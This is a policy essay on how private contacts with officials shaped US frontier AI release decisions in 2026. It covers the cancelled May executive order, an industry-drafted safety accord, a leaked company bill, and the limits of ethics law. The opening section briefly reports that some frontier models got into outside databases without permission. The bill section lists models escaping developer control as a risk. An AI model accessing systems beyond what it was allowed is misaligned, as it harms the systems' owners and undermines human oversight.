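# Informal industry influence over frontier AI safety decisions

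## What informal influence is and who decides on a frontier AI release

In AI policy, informal industry influence means private contact through which people with a financial or career stake in AI try to change government decisions about it. These decisions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, notes that such models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, and that some have got into outside databases without permission (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

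The release decision is whether, when and to whom a company makes a frontier model available. The developer makes it alone or after a government review, and people who stand to gain or lose by it have good reason to contact whoever is deciding or whoever is writing the rules. In May 2026, President Trump rejected a draft executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

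### Where informal influence begins and ends

Informal influence is an attempt by an interested person to change an official decision through contact that leaves no public record and triggers no formal procedure. An interested person is anyone with something to gain or lose from the decision, whether an investor who wants no rules or a donor who holds shares in a safety-minded company and wants strict ones. Only government decisions count as official, so the definition excludes an investor who presses a company's board to ship a model early, even though that may do harm. An attempt counts even if it fails or does good, as when a phone call saves an official from a technical blunder.

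A formal channel, by contrast, is a recorded route of influence, such as public comment on a draft rule, testimony, registered lobbying or a public advisory committee meeting. Access is the opportunity to make a case directly to someone who can change a decision, whether or not the contact is recorded. One common source of access is the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the industry those posts affect. Few people understand frontier AI policy, and they change jobs often. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose in their Carnegie report that one of its writers is now at Anthropic, another is now at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser is now at OpenAI. They worked on the report at think tanks and a university, so these moves are not strictly examples of the revolving door, but they suggest how often the people on either side of a decision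 will already know each other.

Registered lobbying is the practice closest to informal influence, but registered lobbyists disclose a client and a subject, which puts at least part of the contact on record. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a regulator who regularly plays golf with trade association executives and drifts towards the industry's views after talking policy with them. The association may file every form the law requires without creating any record of the golf. The golf is informal influence if the executives were trying to change a decision.

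A bribe is an illegal trade of something valuable for an official act. Other favours are too small to break ethics rules. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had attended dinners that stretched the gift limits as far as possible. Suppose the host of such a dinner has a model under review and argues for its early release during the meal. This is informal influence rather than bribery, because nobody has agreed to a trade.

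Expert advice is hard to separate from informal influence because the adviser with a stake is often the one who knows most. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave Congress "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company. A hearing is a formal channel, but if they had given the same briefing by telephone to get a decision changed, all of it would have been informal influence, including the parts that were true. Advice does not count as informal influence when the adviser has no stake in the answer, or when there is a public record of what the adviser told the official.

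Ordinary political persuasion mostly happens in the open. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would give money to candidates who opposed what it called "misguided regulatory policy". One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials read this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The announcement was political persuasion, however much it alarmed its readers. A private call from one of the firm's partners to one of those officials about a specific pending decision would be informal influence.

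### Regulatory capture

People who worry about such contacts often speak of regulatory capture, a lasting shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, caused by that industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who counts any process through which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms", which covers much of politics.

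Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher bar. Anyone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they should show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. The shift must also be consistent or repeated, so a single bad decision after a phone call does not count as capture.

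Carpenter and Moss are this strict about evidence because scholars have so often been lax. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone, predicting that it would incline more to the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is a prediction by someone who may have had an interest, and no direct evidence of what the commission went on to do. They make a similar complaint about George Stigler, whose 1971 essay founded the economic theory of capture. Stigler proposed to infer a regulation's purpose from its winners and losers, but every regulation leaves somebody better off, so his method will always find winners.

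Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce a regulation's benefit, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation at all, or with a new policy and a new agency. Carpenter and Moss expect weak capture to be fairly common. For frontier AI, this means that evidence that companies have skewed a safety review is not enough to justify abolishing it.

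The public interest is the hard part of the test to define. Scholars have failed to find an objective way to identify capture, according to *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, because its usual definition rests on a value judgement. Carpenter's reply, in a ProMarket article, is to infer the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works fairly well for an agency with a clear statutory duty, but it helps much less with frontier models. Congress has passed no law that sets the terms for releasing one, so anyone who alleges capture has to propose a standard and defend it. Carpenter and Moss accept that interests other than the regulated industry can also capture a regulation, and mention activists who value safety more highly than the public does. The same test therefore applies to donors who want to slow releases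 and companies that want to speed them up.

### The channels that experts report

Wei and colleagues studied these mechanisms in AI policy. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 experts from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The channels below include the six that came up most often, with donations and gifts added for comparison.

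| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it looks like in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Briefings and workshops that frame which risks matter and which rules are thinkable |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, public hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power that steer research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about a model, or releasing only the flattering ones |
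| Status | 7 | Deference to well-known executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, events that companies host with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations, small favours |

These figures count what experts thought important when answering from a list. Nobody measured whether any channel changed a decision. The categories also mix formal and informal influence. "Advocacy" covers both a private dinner and a public hearing, so the figure of 13 is not a count of informal influence.

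The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Some thought it was already pervasive in Congress, while others saw no major problem yet but expected one once there were AI rules to interpret. One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was afterwards the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The sequence is suggestive, but it falls well short of showing that the aide's move caused the second invitation or that the second representative changed anything.

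Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, though many disliked how much influence companies had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the classic worry that big firms would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing a growing threat to the rule of law. The mechanisms they found include large political donations and former policymakers who go on to advise or join major AI companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. These mechanisms are good evidence of effort and opportunity, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard, someone still has to show what the effort changed.

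### Who takes a release decision

A company in the United States needs no federal licence to release a frontier model. The developer decides, normally under its own safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it wants in place first. The company wrote this framework and can change it. Much therefore depends on whether a model's developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", as Amodei (2026) puts it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he has a stake in the matter.

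On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their frontier models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized one of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House and several companies have also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is also voluntary, according to *The Joint Commitment on Frontier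 AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026).

The federal government takes part mostly when developers invite it. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, developers may submit their most advanced models for a 30-day security review before release, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had settled the details and would discuss them with industry partners the next day, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. As of September 10, the White House had still not released the framework to the public, according to a later CBS News article, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

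A small office in the Commerce Department does much of the testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on its findings.

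Officials can also go beyond voluntary measures. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. Transformer attributes the Mythos and Fable decision to a contest among people the president listens to, in which the office's test results counted for little. Transformer argues for a stronger safety agency, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that supports AI safety work.

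California's SB 53 also requires frontier developers to design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and state bodies can check the companies' claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" and note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The company still decides whether to release a model, but others can hold it to a published standard.

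A private conversation could therefore affect whether officials ask to see a model, what they do with a worrying test result, whether the Commerce Department uses export controls, or how strictly a state interprets a company's framework.

### The argument in five premises

New safeguards against informal influence are justified only if all of the following claims are true, and each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

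1. Interested people have private access to the officials who take or shape release decisions. Calendars, visitor logs, messages and sworn testimony can establish this, as can press accounts that draw on several people in the room. It also helps to know who asked for a meeting and did not get one.

2. Access changes decisions. The evidence has to include a comparison with what officials would have done otherwise. A call and then a reversal is suggestive, but the official may have had doubts already, or heard the same argument from ten other people. Studies of many officials at once do better, especially where some outside event cut off a person's access for reasons unrelated to the decision.

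3. The changes harm the public interest. Someone has to state a standard in advance, for instance that no model goes out while its developer knows of a serious gap in the safeguards, and then show that the decision fell short of it. The standard must be able to count against either side, since private pressure can hurry out a dangerous model and can also hold back a useful one to please a rival.

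4. Existing rules miss these contacts. This is a question of law, and the answer may differ for a full-time official, a part-time adviser and a donor. If a rule already covers the contact and nobody enforces it, the remedy is enforcement and the case for a new rule is weaker.

5. Some safeguard would catch the harmful contacts at an acceptable cost. The best evidence comes from places that have tried one and counted the costs, such as expertise that officials no longer hear, or conversations that move somewhere less visible. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence, and one expected disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly.

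The argument can succeed even if nobody demonstrates capture. It needs proof that access changes decisions for the worse, which would come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture but need not show that the shift is repeated. Part of the argument's conclusion requires less proof. Some people will think private access to a public decision is unfair even when it does no measurable harm, because those who would bear the risk of a bad release had no such chance to speak. For them, it is enough that the access exists, current rules don't cover it and a public record would cost little. That would justify publishing who spoke to whom, but probably not a measure with drawbacks as serious as those of barring knowledgeable people from office.

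## How private contacts shaped US frontier AI policy in 2026

Three episodes from 2026 bear on the first two of these premises. In May, President Trump backed out of signing an order on frontier models after last-minute phone calls. In September, technology executives signed a safety pledge that one of them had reportedly drafted. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence. Each time, people with a stake in the outcome had private access to those in power, but it is harder to establish what that access changed.

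### The signing that Trump called off

The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities were so strong that the company had restricted access to it. Kahn reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) that officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the wording and briefed the leading AI companies on it. They settled on a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 90 days before wider release. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were in favour. Semafor also reported OpenAI's support, citing a person familiar with the matter.

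On May 20, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science council, had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March. An unnamed official said that Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it".

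Officials had thought Sacks was on their side. He had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. The night before the ceremony, he began warning that a voluntary review could later become mandatory, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. He reportedly also told Trump that reviews would slow American companies down and help China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays a Politico report that Sacks took the industry's concerns to Trump on Wednesday night, while other accounts say the call was on Thursday morning.

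The Washington Post named two more callers, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build frontier models. A newspaper account, *Silicon override* (2026), attributes the substance of these calls to three anonymous sources. Musk disputed the story, writing that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also disputed it, saying that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the president dropped the order, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Both dispute the timing but confirm a conversation with the president around the time of the decision. A published log of the calls would show whether they came early enough to affect it.

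Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. These reasons match the case that Sacks reportedly made, but the match is weak evidence that a phone call persuaded him. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks had spent a year building Trump's AI agenda around the same idea. Trump would therefore have known the argument without a call.

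People who wanted the order had private access too. Officials had briefed the companies privately, and Semafor's sources said the White House had given OpenAI approval to seek state-level AI rules, despite an earlier executive order that threatened states over unwelcome AI regulation. More than 60 conservatives, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, published a letter that week asking Trump to make testing mandatory, but neither version of the order did so.

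### The draft beside the signed order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on June 2. Someone with knowledge of the negotiations had sent Gizmodo the full May draft, so anyone can compare it with the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Clause | May draft | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (1) | Work with industry to promote AI and secure computer systems | Same |
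| Government's own defences (2a–c) | Agencies act within 30 days | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws (2d) | Treasury forms it within 30 days; companies join voluntarily | Same |
| Grants and hiring (2e–f) | Grant review within 30 days, more cybersecurity hiring within 60 | Same |
| Consultation on the review scheme (3) | Includes the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI | Includes the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director |
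| Which models count (3a) | The National Security Agency's director decides, after classified testing | Same |
| Government access before trusted partners (3b) | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Choice of trusted partners (3b) | Developer and government choose together | Same |
| Mandatory licensing (3c) | Order authorizes none | Same |
| Crime (4) | Attorney General gives priority to AI-enabled hacking | Same |
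| General provisions (5) | Order creates no enforceable rights | Same |

Otherwise the texts differ only in minor wording, such as abbreviations and capital letters. BGR found the same two differences, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the draft "nearly identical". Even the longer window was modest, because ninety days was a maximum, no developer had to offer access, and the period ended when the model went to the trusted partners, the outside organizations with early access. Neither text specifies how long those partners have the model before its public release.

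At a Senate hearing the day after the signing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied that the administration had scaled the order back. He said the only change from an earlier draft was to cut the deadline for the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the order "watered-down" and recalled a draft that was "stronger than strictly voluntary", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Neither description fits the draft that Gizmodo published, which already gave Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse and required nothing of companies. The two men may have been referring to other versions. Bessent may also have confused the clearinghouse deadline with the review window, which did fall from 90 days to 30.

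### Whether the calls made the difference

Sacks's call is the most likely cause of Thursday's cancellation. Several outlets reported the call, which came after Wednesday's invitations and before the cancellation. But their accounts come from unnamed officials, some of whom may have worked on the order. Those who did would have a reason to blame an outsider rather than admit that they never convinced the president.

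One source offered a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and saw the order as something for "doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. That dislike can help explain why a short call was enough to stop him, but not why he stopped on that particular morning. He presumably hated regulation just as much on Wednesday, when his staff sent out the invitations, and on June 2, when he signed almost the same text.

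Another explanation is that the objectors had allies inside the administration. Semafor's sources said the push succeeded because Musk and others could appeal to officials at the National Economic Council and to Vice President Vance's staff. Kahn also mentions reported efforts to get Vance's staff to raise concerns with Trump. If that is right, the president may have heard the objections from his own people, and the order might have run into trouble even without any outside calls. Support from the council would be surprising, though. Its director, Kevin Hassett, had suggested a week earlier that the administration would license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and the White House chief of staff had publicly rebuked him.

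Trump and the callers may also have been sincerely worried about delay and China. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, concede that a company that joins a 90-day review ships its model later than one that stays out. They also doubt that CAISI had enough staff for the reviews, and cite policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if every developer used the full window, officials would be reviewing about six models at any time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. The shorter window may therefore have made the order more workable, whatever the callers' motives.

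A sincere worry does not rule out influence, because a caller can change a decision with a good argument. The case that the calls mattered would be weaker if Trump already had the worry, or if others were raising it through the ordinary process. There is some evidence for the second possibility, since BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for a window of only 14days. Gizmodo, citing Politico, gives a more trivial motive for the decision, which is that several top chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. That might explain a postponement but not a shorter window.

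The signed order differs from the draft in few ways that the calls could explain. Sacks's greatest fear was reportedly that a voluntary review would become mandatory, but the signed order adds no protection against this. The clause ruling out mandatory licensing was already in the draft, word for word. The new role for the Secretary of Commerce probably reflects a struggle within the government, since Kahn describes the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competing to run the tests. The remaining changes are a 12-day delay, which moved the deadline for designing the review scheme from July 20 to August 1, and a cut of up to 60 days in the voluntary review. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and formerly Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

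For the second premise, the May calls are decent evidence that access can delay a decision, but weaker evidence that it changed the decision's substance. They provide little evidence about harm. Nobody has identified a model that needed more than 30 days of government testing and did not get it.

### The accord that Zuckerberg reportedly wrote

The calls in May may have led officials to remove something from a text they had written. In September, Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the text of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence himself. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, when they sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping.

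Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, draws on Gold's report and a later one in Politico to describe what happened next. Zuckerberg discussed some principles with Nvidia head Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives, whom Huang then helped to win over. They agreed on the text at a White House lunch with Trump on September 29, about a week after the dinner. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the wording beforehand.

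This account of who wrote the accord relies on unnamed sources, three cited by Gold and five by Politico, some of whom may be the same people. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The lunch itself is publicly documented. Trump posted the seating chart and the accord online, and Zuckerberg explained the accord's terms to reporters outside the White House, calling it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on.

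Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. The six companies that did were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still cautious, telling reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

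The accord sets out its controls and audits on a single page. As signed, it had no penalties or timetable. It gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. If the auditor finds a serious problem, it is reported to the board, which answers to shareholders who may want the model on sale. Trump said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise, and that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement.

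Some deadlines came later, though missing one still carries no penalty. On December 3, officials met the signatories, and the White House announced that the companies would hire an auditor and form their internal teams by December 31. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

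The link between contact and outcome is stronger here than in May, because Zuckerberg's draft reportedly became the basis of the agreement. It is less clear what would have happened without the accord. Rugaber and colleagues report that, on the same day, Trump promised that his government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". If the alternative was no action, Zuckerberg's private initiative slightly increased scrutiny of AI companies.

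However, the alternative to the accord may have been a law. Three weeks earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill, which her sources thought was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Johnson, as Speaker, strongly influences what the House votes on. If he or other legislators treat the accord as a reason to wait, the dinner conversation will have done the public much more harm than if it had only produced a weak pledge. There is no good evidence yet that they have treated it that way.

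### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic has confirmed the main facts about its draft bill. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, citing three anonymous people who knew of the company's effort to promote it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson then acknowledged the draft and said it reflected proposals Anthropic had been making to legislators since June. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft had gone to "a small number of congressional offices" already working on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

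Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by going to federal court. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino maintained that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers.

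Independent evaluators would check the companies and their models. They would register with the Commerce Department, could certify themselves, and could take payment from the company they evaluated as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk they found. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, but not child safety or civil rights laws.

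Many critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. That bill sets standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI argued that without such standards, auditors would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that under the draft, Commerce could never set its own standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But he says the draft handles company security and models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act does.

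The court procedure drew the most anger. The judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of releasing the model. Because the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law. Mowshowitz wanted the government to take a model down before arguing the case in court, rather than after.

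Anthropic conceded some points. Cimino said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it to leave states a larger role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators. He accepted that the risk thresholds, which came from California law, probably needed review. He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is large and officials could abuse it, but agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. His political reason for overriding state law at all was that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that doesn't limit regulation somewhere.

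Anthropic has some reason to fear abuse. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself. Legislators need to know about such an interest when a safety-minded company offers help with a safety bill. In June, Anthropic had publicly urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Without the leak, critics could not have argued that the private text fell short of this public position.

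Companies often send draft legislation to Congress, a practice close to registered lobbying. Lobbyists' filings, however, would list a client and a subject but not the wording a company wants. Nobody has shown that the draft changed a vote or that its wording reached another bill. The clearest effect came from its publication, as Anthropic promised to revise a central provision within three days of Politico's story.

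### For and against policy by phone call

The White House publicly defends private contact with the industry. Its spokesperson Kush Desai told Basu in September that Trump listens to a variety of experts, and that his "open line of communication with tech leaders" was a major reason America's technological lead had grown. Trump also initiates some of this contact. That month, Huang paused a live interview at a technology conference to take a call from Trump, who dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" in front of the audience.

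Speed is an advantage of such contact. The accord was signed about a week after the dinner, whereas officials negotiated for weeks over an order that the president then declined to sign. A government that learns of a dangerous flaw in a new model may have days to respond, and the quickest way to understand the flaw is to call the people who built the model. Those people also know things that officials don't. Kahn notes that CAISI's staff may lack classified information and advanced cybersecurity skills. A direct call can also let the president hear an objection that his staff have filtered out.

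The need for expertise is a poor defence of Sacks's call to Trump in May, though. Officials had already told the companies about the order, and Sacks had attended the briefings, where he could have raised his objections in front of people able to answer them. He called Trump without those people's knowledge, so they had no chance to respond. The need for speed doesn't justify keeping such calls secret either, because writing down a call afterwards does not slow it.

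Frazier and Rozenshtein object mainly to the lack of a dependable process for settling disagreements. When the president can undo weeks of work after a phone call, they argue, policy depends on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". They also think opponents of the order were hurting their own cause. Without a settled procedure, the government still gets involved with new models, but through back channels and on terms that change from case to case. In Kahn's example, the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies, but did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, which tests had found almost as capable. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect that after a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, a government with no procedure would panic and regulate too much.

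They published this a week before Trump signed the order, so their fear that he had abandoned it was wrong. Frazier was also defending his own idea, since he and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had earlier called for a similar testing period. Their complaint about process holds up better, because nobody can tell from the signed order why 90 days became 30 or who asked for the change.

They look to Congress for stability. Anthropic's draft shows that private contact happens there too, but Congress must introduce a bill and vote on it in public before a company's draft can become law. Even without the leak, critics of the draft would have had a chance to object before it bound anyone, while the officials who wrote the May order had about three hours to object.

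## What ethics and lobbying law covers and where it stops

The phone calls in May 2026, the dinner conversation in September and the bill that Anthropic circulated were probably all legal. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and no US law requires everyone who does so in private to leave a record. Congress has passed separate laws on bribes, conflicts of interest, former officials, lobbyists and advisory committees. Each covers only certain people and conduct, so whether a private call about a frontier model is legal depends largely on who makes it.

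### Bribery

Section 201 of the U.S. Code's chapter *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012) makes it a crime to offer a bribe to a federal official, full-time or part-time, and for the official to accept one. Prosecutors must prove a trade for an official act, so they have little evidence against someone who calls an official, gave to a campaign the year before, and doesn't mention the donation.

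The Supreme Court made bribery harder to prove in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia, and his wife had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event at the governor's mansion. The Court unanimously threw out McDonnell's conviction, holding that setting up a meeting, calling another official or hosting an event is not by itself an official act. The official has to decide or act on a specific, formal matter, or press or advise another official to do so. An aide who took a gift to press the Commerce Department to clear a model would therefore be guilty of bribery, but one who took it just to put a donor through to the president might not be.

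*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned section 666, which covers state and local officials whose governments receive federal money. An Indiana mayor had taken $13,000 from a truck dealer after his city bought trucks from it. The Court held that section 666 covers payments agreed before the official act and leaves later rewards to state and local law. People often cite the case as a further narrowing of section 201, but that section still makes it a crime to reward a federal official afterwards. *Snyder* matters more for California, New York and Illinois, whose officials will interpret frontier developers' safety frameworks.

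### Particular matters and broad policy

Most conflict-of-interest rules apply only when an official or former official deals with a "particular matter". Federal regulations define this as a decision that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. A review of one company's model is a particular matter, and so is a safety standard for trucks on interstate highways, because truck operators are an identifiable class.

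Broad policy falls outside the definition. A handout from the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these rules for the executive branch, lists examples such as a bill to overhaul the tax code, a proposal for broad health care reform and economists' advice to the president on growth. This limit makes sense because nearly everyone has a financial interest in tax law, so a stricter rule would disqualify nearly everyone from writing it.

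Some rules are narrower still and apply only to a particular matter involving specific parties, such as a lawsuit, contract or application. The truck standard would not count, because it names no company.

This leaves much of the work on an executive order outside the rules. The clauses of Executive Order 14409 on the government's own cyber defences and on hiring are clearly broad policy. An official with shares in an AI company could work on them, or on a general strategy to speed up AI, even if the shares rose as a result. The clause on reviewing frontier models affects only a handful of developers, so it is probably a particular matter, and an official with a stake in one of those developers should stay out of it. But the clause names no developer, so it has no specific parties. Rules that apply only to matters with specific parties, including the permanent ban on former officials, do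 not cover it.

The reason for exempting broad policy is weaker for AI than for taxes. A general statement that the government will not slow AI development formally concerns the whole economy, but it may be worth billions to a few companies and their investors.

### Financial conflicts and the president's exemption

Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* is the main rule on financial conflicts. It makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part personally and substantially, including by giving advice, in a particular matter that the official knows will affect their own finances. The rule also covers the financial interests of the official's spouse, minor children, business partners and outside employers, and of any company with which the official is negotiating a job. A tester negotiating a job with Anthropic could not work on the review of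 an Anthropic model, but a tester who only hopes to work there some day could.

An official with a conflict can sell the asset, withdraw from the matter or obtain a waiver. The person who appointed the official may grant a waiver if they find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the official's integrity. Members of advisory committees can also get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The agency must release a copy of any waiver to anyone who asks, but may black out parts. Sacks had waivers for his crypto and AI investments while he advised Trump. The crypto waiver said that the decision was ultimately for the White House, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

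None of this applies to the president. In 1989, Congress amended the definitions in the U.S. Code to exclude the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges from the word "officer". The usual argument for the exclusion is that a president cannot hand a decision to someone else as an ordinary official can. However, it means the president is allowed to own shares in the developer of a frontier model while having the power to overrule everyone else on that model.

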